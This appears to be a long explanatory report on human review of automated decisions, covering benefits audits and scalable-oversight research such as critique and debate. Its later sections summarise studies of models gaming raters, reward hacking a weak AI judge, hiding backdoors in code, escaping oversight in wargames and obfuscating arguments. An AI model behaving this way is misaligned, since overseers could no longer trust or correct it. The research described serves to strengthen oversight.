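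For now the rules have little force. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, deployers have 60 days to fix violations, and individuals get no new right to sue. A court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has also suspended enforcement. LawFuel reported in June that the suspension covered both the new law and the one it replaced, and according to Staney it lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

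### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these tests assume that a capable reviewer with enough time would protect people. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, the weakest of the three approaches Green identifies. The other two call for human discretion or meaningful human input.

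According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. Because the policies assume that they can, an agency can use a faulty or unjust algorithm and point to the person overseeing it as the safeguard. Blame then falls on a junior employee instead of the agency or the company that sold it the system. On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

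Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a person checking it. If the agency relies on human oversight, it must produce evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

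Green's proposal would have helped most in Michigan and Australia. Michigan could have tested MiDAS on a few hundred old claims, and an error rate anywhere near 85% would have been obvious within days. Australian officials would have had to defend income averaging in public despite having legal advice against it. The proposal would not have applied to Cigna, because Green deals only with governments, but an insurance regulator could ask for the same evidence.

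Later research supports Green's scepticism that people can make up for a bad system, but not the broader claim that human reviewers are useless. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people improved results when they were better than the AI at the task and worsened them when they were not. An agency cannot know which applies to its own staff without testing them, which is a good argument for Green's demand for evidence.

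### Does imperfect review still help?

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that review can be worth having even if it is unreliable. Medicare Advantage appeals reversed about 380,000 refusals in a year. Most people never appeal, but if regulators had dropped the right to appeal for that reason, those patients would have been worse off. Michigan's findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as the automated ones. If the staff were responsible for even part of that difference, they spared thousands of people a false accusation.

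The reply is weaker where review costs the organisation nothing and changes nothing, as with Cigna's batches. Removing that approval wouldn't reduce protection, and patients would at least know that nobody had read their claims.

Imperfect review might also deter bad decisions, since an organisation that expects to lose appeals has a reason to decide more carefully. The strength of this effect depends on the penalty. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment, 11.5% of patients appeal, and all of them win. The insurer still saves an average of $885 per refusal, before the cost of handling appeals. Removing that gain would take a penalty of about $7,700 for each lost appeal, on top of the cost of the treatment. Most wrong refusals are probably not deliberate, but an insurer has little reason to look for mistakes that save it money.

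Green's proposal has drawbacks. While an agency gathers evidence and waits for approval, people remain subject to the existing procedure, which may also be slow and inconsistent. The public approval could itself become a formality if few people read the justification. Evidence from before the launch can go out of date when the software, staff or caseload changes, so an agency would need to keep measuring its reviewers' catch rate after approval.

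It is possible to get the evidence, however. Colorado tested its question-drafting tool on old claims, so the trial put no claimant at risk. An agency that had bought the software and promised human review without a trial might never have found out how little time the software saved.

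## Which decisions should people still read?

An agency that has tested its reviewers still has to decide which cases to give them. Reviewers who get a random sample spend most of their time on correct decisions, but if the AI system selects the cases, they never see the errors it made with high confidence. Most organisations need both methods, and a few kinds of decision need a human reader regardless of the system's confidence.

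### What one review is worth

The value of reviewing a single case is:

value = (chance the decision is wrong × catch rate × harm averted) − (chance it is right × wrongful override rate × harm of a wrongful override) − cost of the review

The table applies this to two decisions, using assumed figures and a reviewer who costs €30 an hour.

| | Removing a post as spam | Ending someone's benefit |
|---|---|---|
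| Chance the decision is wrong | 2% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Harm averted by correcting an error | €5 | €5,000 |
| Wrongful override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harm of a wrongful override | €1 | €2,000 |
| Cost of the review | €0.50 (one minute) | €30 (one hour) |
| Value of the review | −€0.45 | €101 |

On these figures, a person should read the benefit case but not the spam case. Reading the spam case would be worth the cost only if losing the post did more than about €42 of harm, as it might for a small shop's advertisement or a protest group's announcement. With the other figures unchanged, a spam removal is worth reading if the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 17%, and a decision to end a benefit is worth reading if that chance exceeds about 1.7%.

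The formula counts only the correction of individual cases. A claimant's interest in being heard could justify reading a case that fails this test.

Ranking cases by the chance of error alone can waste reviewers' time on errors they can't fix. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking a language model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix them, how much harm they would do, and what the review costs. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, this ranking nearly tied with a simple ranking by risk on the paper's basic measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that advantage depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

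### How deferral works

Nobody knows in advance how likely a particular decision is to be wrong. Deferral, a rule by which the system passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them itself, usually relies on the system's confidence as an estimate. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe a version for content moderation:

1. A language model judges whether a post breaks a rule. It can also answer that it lacks evidence or that the rule is unclear.
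2. A second, much simpler model estimates the chance that this answer is right. It uses signals such as the probability the language model assigned to its answer and the confidence it reported.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the post goes to a person. Otherwise the answer stands.

The researchers chose the threshold that minimised the combined cost of reviews and missed errors. They assumed that a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error, and the best threshold was consistently near 50%. However, they based the cost of a missed error on the business the company would lose, which may be far less than the harm to the person whose post disappears. Counting that harm would justify more reviews. They also assumed that reviewers catch every error they receive, and allowing for reviewers' mistakes would justify fewer reviews.

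An organisation with a fixed team can instead rank its decisions by confidence and send people as many of the least certain ones as they can read. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 500 of them wrong, and the team can review 1,000:

| System's confidence | Decisions | Errors | Decisions a reviewer reads per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
| 80–95% | 2,000 | 150 | 13 |
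| Above 95% | 7,000 | 100 | 70 |

With the threshold at 80%, the cases sent to reviewers contain 250 errors, five times as many as 1,000 random cases would. At a catch rate of 60%, reviewers correct 150 of them. Another 250 errors are in cases that nobody reviews.

The threshold can also change with the length of the queue, as it did for the busy reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Under the approach in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system should decide more borderline cases itself when many others are already waiting for review. This is efficient, but it makes a person's chance of human review depend partly on when their case arrives.

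### Confident errors

The 100 errors above 95% confidence are the hardest for reviewers to find, and a system can make such errors for reasons that its confidence score cannot reflect. In the Colombian cartoon case, the mistake was in the image bank, so even a perfectly accurate confidence score for the match would not have sent the comment to a reviewer.

Language models are also often overconfident. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found that all six were too sure of their answers. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on those items averaged 73 percentage points. When people reviewed the half of the items that a model was least confident about, the error rate in the other half fell for every model, but by very different amounts. These were small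 models, well behind the best of 2026, so the exact figures will date quickly.

A standard correction called temperature scaling shrank the average gap between the models' confidence and their real accuracy by a factor of three to six. But it left the order of the cases unchanged, so a team that always reads the 1,000 least certain cases will read the same 1,000 after the correction. The correction helps when an organisation uses a fixed threshold, such as the 17% chance of error for spam removals, because the score then has to match the real chance of error.

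A deferral system can also fail to learn about its confident errors because, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out, it gets human feedback only on the cases it defers. This is the selective labels problem again, and reviewers can't solve it by reading only doubtful cases.

### Modelling the reviewer

A case that is hard for the machine may be even harder for the person. Suppose a system correctly judges 70% of posts that might be satire and 70% of posts in a regional dialect. A reviewer who doesn't speak the dialect correctly judges 90% of the possible satire but only 60% of the dialect posts. A confidence threshold would send this reviewer both kinds of post. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate how well the person would do, so they would send the reviewer the possible satire and either leave the dialect posts to the system or find someone who speaks the dialect. Vaccaro and colleagues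 found that people improved results only on tasks they were better at than the AI, which is a strong argument for this approach.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested the idea on pictures labelled by people. The researchers used these labels to simulate three experts, each reliable on only some kinds of picture. The experts their method chose were more accurate than those chosen by a rule that deferred whenever the system's confidence was below 50% and then picked an expert at random. A random choice should be easy to beat, so the result shows that the method works but not how much a real team would gain.

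Even a skilled reviewer can help with a case only if their answer could change the decision. Suppose an agency stops a payment only if the chance of fraud is above 90%. If the system estimates 40% and an expert's opinion could raise that to 60% at most, the payment goes ahead either way. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranks cases by predicting the person's answer, how it would change the estimate, and the value of the resulting decision. In tests with 25 pairings of a human reader and a task, this ranking produced better decisions on average than two learning-to-defer methods, whether people could review 5% of cases or 50%, though its lead over one of the methods was much smaller.

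These methods need records that many organisations don't have. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that training cases have known answers and a recorded decision from each expert, and acknowledges that experts' behaviour may change. Such change is likely, since a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in a quiet month may catch far fewer when the queue triples. The paper also warns that error rates may differ between groups of people. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) offers a partial solution, a method that learns what each person is good at while they work and respects limits on their workload.

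A person doesn't have to review the whole case, either. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) has an AI assess every factor in a decision and asks a person to judge only some of them. In a benefits claim, software could add up the claimant's earnings while an official decides whether the claimant's account of leaving a job is credible. This saves time only if the official can judge that part without reading the rest of the file.

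### Risk tiers

All these methods depend on predictions that can be confidently wrong. An organisation can avoid that dependence for its most serious decisions by sorting them by their consequences, which it usually knows beforehand:

| Consequences of an error | Example | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | Removing spam | Complaints and an audit sample |
| Moderate | Suspending an account for a week | Doubtful cases, complaints and an audit sample |
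| Severe or hard to reverse | Ending a benefit | Every case before the decision takes effect, plus an audit sample |

The top tier has to be small enough for the available reviewers to read carefully. Organisations may be tempted to keep it small by labelling serious decisions as moderate, so someone outside the team with the backlog should set the tiers.

### Auditing a random sample

Because auditors pick an audit sample at random, it can include the confident errors that deferral leaves out.

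Suppose auditors examine 300 decisions and find no errors. If 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of decisions examined.

If the sample does contain errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

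1.96 × √[error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ cases in the sample]

If 50 of 1,000 sampled cases are wrong, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true error rate probably lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The total number of decisions barely affects the margin unless the sample is a large share of the total, and even with 1,000 cases out of 10,000, the margin shrinks only to 1.3 points. A team of 20 that spends eight minutes on each case could therefore audit a platform in a day, whether the platform made 100,000 decisions or 20 million.

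The formula works only if auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, they will find 30 errors instead of 50 and report an error rate of 3%, give or take 1.1 points. The true rate of 5% is outside that range, and a larger sample would narrow the range without correcting the estimate. Auditors therefore need more time and evidence than ordinary reviewers, and a second auditor should check some of the cases without knowing the first one's conclusion.

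### Rare disasters and small groups

A random sample is unlikely to catch errors that are rare but severe. If ten decisions in a million wrongly cut off someone's electricity, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Auditors need to look for such cases directly, for example by examining every disconnection of a household with a registered medical device.

A sample can miss problems in small groups in the same way. Suppose speakers of one language make up 0.5% of users and the system gets 20% of their cases wrong. A sample of 1,000 cases would include about five of theirs, with about one error, which nobody would notice. A separate sample of 300 cases from this group would put the error rate at about 20%, plus or minus 4.5 points.

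Auditors then have to weight each sample's error rate by its group's share of all decisions. If they find 60 errors in those 300 cases and 50 in 1,000 cases from everyone else, weighting gives the correct overall error rate, about 5.1%. Combining the samples without weighting gives 8.5%.

Tax authorities face the same choice between finding errors and estimating how common they are. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study with the US Internal Revenue Service, combined both goals in one method for selecting tax returns to audit. The method recovered about as much money as methods aimed only at revenue, and its estimate of how much tax people underpay was unbiased but less precise.

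In the example of 10,000 daily decisions, reviewers could spend 50 of their 1,000 reviews on random cases above 95% confidence. They would make at most about seven fewer corrections a day. After 20 working days they would have examined 1,000 confident decisions, including about 14 errors they would never have seen through deferral.

### Auditing unemployment insurance and food stamps

American unemployment insurance already relies on random audits. According to the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*, investigators check about 24,000 cases a year, with 360 in each of the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 in each of the others. *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (Miller, 2026) reports that the programme's improper payment rate was 14.9% in fiscal 2025, or about $5.6 billion.

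A sample of payments cannot reveal wrongful refusals, so the department also audits refusals. Each year, it audits at least 150 in each state for each of three categories: too little past income, the reason for leaving a job, and other conditions such as looking for work. Investigators read the file and conduct new interviews, so they can find evidence that the original official never saw. *Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over ten years were improper.

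National averages hide large differences between states. In 2023, 11% of refusals for too little past income were improper nationally, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. Georgia's figure comes from only 146 cases and has a margin of error of about eight points, but even the low end of that range is far above the national average. In the audits, wrong wage records accounted for 98% of Georgia's errors in this category. In California, nearly three-quarters of the errors came from mishandling a rule that lets people qualify on more recent wages, though most of those refusals would have been correct anyway.

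The food stamp programme, SNAP, audits payments in more depth. In fiscal 2023, reviewers examined 45,467 of 22.2 million households. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) estimate in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* that these reviews cost $100 million a year. That is about $2,200 per case. State reviewers interview participants again and spend much longer on each case than the officials who decided it, and federal staff then check about a third of the reviewed cases.

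The US Department of Agriculture's latest error rate, for fiscal 2025, is 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined (USDA, 2026). The rate is a share of dollars, not of households. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, points out that it includes some paperwork mistakes, such as a landlord's missing phone number, and leaves out people whom a state wrongly refused. A state could therefore lower its error rate by refusing doubtful applicants.

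From October 2027, states will have a stronger reason to do so. A state with an error rate below 6% will pay none of the cost of benefits, while others will pay 5% of it from an error rate of 6%, 10% from 8%, and 15% from 10%. These bands are too narrow for the samples, because a typical state's estimate has a margin of about 2.2 points either way and the middle bands are only 2 points wide. Based on its 2023 figures, California would have had a 48% chance of paying 15%, or more than $2 billion, and a 52% chance of paying nothing under a temporary exemption for states with the very highest rates.

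### Checking benefits before payment

Some reviews aim to correct cases instead of measuring errors. By law, the Social Security Administration must check at least half of the disability claims that state examiners approve, before it pays them. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for fiscal 2024:

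- reviewers checked 358,000 decisions at a total cost of $74 million, or about $207 each
- they sent back about 14,700, and examiners reversed about 5,700 of those
- after appeals, the agency expects about 3,200 reversals to stand, saving $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes.

Fewer than 1% of the reviews led to a lasting change, but each of those changes was worth about $290,000, so the reviews saved about $12 for every dollar they cost. In terms of the value-of-review formula, the very large sum at stake outweighed the small chance of error.

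The agency expects more than four in ten of the reversals to be overturned on appeal. Some claimants may win with new evidence, but others had a valid approval that the review took away, at least temporarily. The savings figure does not include this harm. The law requires these checks only for approvals, so they protect public money but do not help claimants whom an examiner wrongly refused.

Choosing the right cases to review can matter more than reviewing many. GAO's *SSA Could Save Millions by Targeting Reviews of State Disability Decisions* (1990) found that the 1988 reviews corrected only about 10.5% of wrongful approvals and saved $69 million. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that concentrating on error-prone cases would have saved another $32 million. In 2024, each dollar spent on reviews saved an average of $14 in the main disability insurance programme and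 $3.30 in Supplemental Security Income, which supports people with little money. These averages do not show what one more review in either programme would save.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of whether sampled review improves decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges hear appeals from veterans refused disability benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. When these attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

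The attorneys read a random selection of drafts, so a later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would show the effect of the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions to the next court about as often as unreviewed ones, and the court overturned or sent back similar shares of each.

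The attorneys applied a very lenient standard. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found inadequate reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed or returned about three-quarters of them. That is a reversal rate, not an error rate, but the comparison on the same decisions is strong evidence that the attorneys were too lenient.

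The Board also had a reason to keep the standard lenient. It used the reviews to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which was 91–95%, and every error the attorneys recorded would have lowered that rate. David Ames, who used to run the review office and co-wrote the study, told Stanford News in *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) that talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number". Judges also had little time to improve their work. They had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, which left less than two hours for a file that typically has thousands of pages.

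Much of this had not changed when GAO examined the Board again. *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (Curda, 2023) reports that reviewers still recorded an error only if they considered it "undebatable" and most of the review team agreed. Judges could ignore the feedback, and the Board did not track whether they corrected their drafts. Board officials said the court's standard for an adequate explanation is subjective. That may account for part of the gap, but they had not analysed why the court sent so many cases back.

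The Board's sampling was statistically sound. In fiscal 2022, its reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 decisions under the newer appeals process, an error rate of 8.1% with a margin of about 1.3 points. This was a precise estimate of how often judges made indisputable mistakes, but that is much less useful than knowing how often veterans got the wrong decision.

### Acting on an audit

Even a good audit corrects few cases directly. If a system makes a million decisions and gets 5% wrong, auditors who examine 1,000 can correct about 50 errors, leaving about 49,950. People outside the sample benefit only if the organisation fixes the cause of the errors or finds the other people affected.

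Measuring errors does not ensure that anyone fixes them. Despite annual audits, the national rate of improper refusals of unemployment benefits stayed between about 10% and 15% in each category from 2011 to 2023, apart from a rise in 2020 and a brief fall in 2022.

Strong incentives can corrupt the audit. Virginia's social services department admitted that from 2010 to 2015 it told its food stamp reviewers to find ways to call decisions correct and, if they couldn't, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The state won federal bonuses for its low error rate in three of those years and later paid $7.1 million to settle the matter, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. Reviewers who objected said their manager had threatened to fire them.

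The body that draws the sample and decides what counts as an error should be independent of the one that benefits from a good result, whether people or AI systems do the checking. It also needs a rule, set in advance, for how to respond to the results. Food stamp penalties have long followed a sensible rule, which still applies alongside the new cost sharing. A state faces a penalty only if even the low end of the margin of error for its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years running.

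A platform could adopt a similar rule for a filter that removes posts, and switch the filter off if the low end of the margin exceeds 5%. With a sample of 1,000, that would take at least 66 errors. If auditors found 55, the platform would have good reason to examine another 3,000 cases before deciding.

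## Can AI help people judge what they could not judge alone?

Sampling and deferral reduce the number of cases people must read, but they don't make each case easier to judge. An official with a file of several hundred pages and half an hour to decide may be unable to judge even one case properly. AI developers met a similar problem when they trained language models on human ratings, and they call the search for solutions scalable oversight.

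### Rating answers that are too hard to check

To make a language model more useful, developers ask people to rate its answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. The method fails when raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that the model may then learn to give flawed answers that exploit its raters' biases. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

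An adjudicator who must approve an AI system's draft decision is in much the same position as these raters. Both see a polished answer, have limited time, and may be less expert in the material than the system. But developers can tolerate some random mistakes among thousands of ratings, whereas each of an adjudicator's mistakes affects a particular person. On the other hand, training rewards a model for whatever its raters miss, while a benefits system is under no such pressure unless its vendor tunes it to win officials' approval.

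An AI model can help people make better judgments even when it is unreliable. In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, participants who could chat with a language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. The later methods give that help more structure.

### Critique, decomposition and debate

In critique, a model reads a question and a proposed answer, quotes the parts it flags as wrong and explains why. A person then checks each objection. The method assumes that checking a reported mistake is easier than finding one.

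In decomposition, a model splits a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer, then combines the answers. This works only if the smaller questions are easier and their answers together settle the original question.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

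Debate often includes decomposition, because the two sides keep narrowing their disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model claims that a function returns the wrong value, the other defends it, and after a few exchanges they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

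### A benefits denial in dispute

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims disability benefits. An AI system recommends refusing the claim because she can stand for six hours a day, as her old job requires. Reading her 480-page file at half a minute a page would take four hours.

A critic model reports that the recommendation relies on a medical report from before her operation, ignores her surgeon's note, and gives the wrong age. The official checks and finds the age is correct. The other two objections look serious.

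Decomposition then splits the case into three questions: how long the job requires her to stand, how long she can stand now, and whether any limitation will last long enough to qualify. If the evidence on the job's requirements and the limitation's duration is clear, only her current ability to stand needs a debate.

The model defending the refusal quotes page 112, where a doctor wrote in March that she could stand for six hours. Its opponent quotes page 303, where the surgeon set a limit of two hours in July, after the operation. The defender replies that the surgeon was describing her recovery, and quotes a physiotherapy record from November on page 410 that calls her standing tolerance normal. The opponent answers that page 410 has another patient's number on it.

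The official opens page 410 and compares the numbers. If the page belongs to someone else, the refusal no longer has any evidence of recovery to support it. The official also reads pages 112 and 303 to check that the quotations are fair, and so settles the dispute by reading three of the 480 pages.

However, the official has to trust that the remaining 477 pages contain nothing important that both models missed. If the opponent had overlooked the patient number, the official might have refused the claim based on a stranger's medical record.

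### Early experiments

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Reviewers without help found 27% of these flaws, while reviewers who saw eight critiques found 45%, still less than half. The writers of the flawed summaries considered about the same share of the reviewers' objections valid in both groups (73% and 71%), so the critiques did not simply make reviewers object more. The researchers also found signs that models could recognise some poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them.

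In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, recorded them, and later rated critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written each critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review.

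CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more nonexistent ones, so whoever sets up a critic has to choose how many false alarms to accept.

When errors are rare, most of the flags a reviewer sees are false alarms. If a system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a critic flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones, only 16 of the critic's 114 flags mark real errors.

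OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. Part of the gap exists because second raters in the first test saw only answers the critic had flagged, so the critic may be as useful for selecting cases as for helping people judge them.

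Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the best early result for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a science-fiction story debated a question about it before a judge who had not read it. Software marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

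| Help for the judge | People's accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered about 89% of similar questions correctly. AI judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was made more persuasive. The theory of debate predicts this because a persuasive liar does less damage when an equally persuasive opponent contradicts it.

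Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found much smaller benefits. They used AI judges throughout and ran nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but the adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. Debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks it made little or no difference. Even with a hidden text, debate helped less than letting the judge read the text.

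Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. A single adviser convinced the AI judges as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Debate made the judges much better at rejecting the wrong choices. A system like Nevada's, which drafts a ruling and explains it to an official, is a single adviser in this sense.

### How little a judge has to read

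Researchers have also studied what debate could achieve in principle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits of information a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a long calculation made up of simple logical steps, each with two inputs:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
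2. Bob either accepts the calculation or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge reads which step Bob named, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs.

For a calculation of this kind,

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

With about a million steps, Bob can identify one with 20 bits. Three more bits give the step's result and its two inputs, so the judge reads at most 23 bits. With a billion steps, the limit rises only to 33 bits.

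The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, that every step follows an exact rule, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The review of a benefits file meets none of these conditions. Doubling the file's length adds only one bit to the information needed to identify a page, but the official still has to decide what the page means, which takes most of the time.

Real debaters also have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In the warehouse worker's case, the model defending the refusal could split its argument into 200 small claims about posture, pain and medication. Its opponent might be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which claim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early trials of debate.

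In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, a prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator only states how probable each of them is. The prover then has to pick a probability that it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until the question is small enough for a person to answer. If the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong, the estimator wins. Because the estimator can express doubt without locating the flaw, hiding it among 200 claims no longer helps the prover.

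The researchers prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing power. An honest prover can also win if it can find a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument that requires 20 independent claims to all be true is unstable. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance, but if each has a 95% chance, the conclusion has only a 36% chance. The original proof contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by redefining stability. The result still depends on people answering the smallest questions correctly.

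The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. In a benefits case, this means that someone with a valid but complicated claim may lose if a model has to prove that the claimant qualifies. If a model has to prove that the refusal is right instead, the agency may end up paying a few people who don't qualify. Since a wrongful refusal usually does more harm, agencies should give the role of prover to the model that defends the refusal.

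### When the models outgrow their judges

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight fares as the gap in ability widens. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in 11. But a model that is 400 points weaker in general may be less far behind at a particular kind of oversight. The researchers had language models play four games, gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, and fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability. They then estimated the overseer's success when the general gap is 400 points:

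| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every check succeeds, so three checks that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time.

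*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate ranked first among the four oversight games. But a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates and almost none of the other games, so debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than no oversight. More encouragingly, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue, that a public ranking of chatbots measures general ability, and that the debaters oppose each other instead of colluding. All the overseers were models, so the results provide little evidence about how well a human official would review a case file.

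Debate may be more useful for training a system than for checking its individual decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge as its only source of reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

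In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. A vendor that trains a critic to persuade officials could likewise end up with a tool that finds something wrong with every decision.

### People as judges, 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies tested debate on people, with less impressive results than Khan and colleagues reported. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

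The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the person had been right. In 140 such sessions, people gave up their correct answer about half the time. People with mainstream views kept their correct answers much more often with debate than with the single adviser. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser again failed to help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

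The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks, because people who start below 50% can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, too few to rule out that chance explains the gap between their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. Still, in both this study and Rahman and colleagues', people improved with two opposing advisers but not with one.

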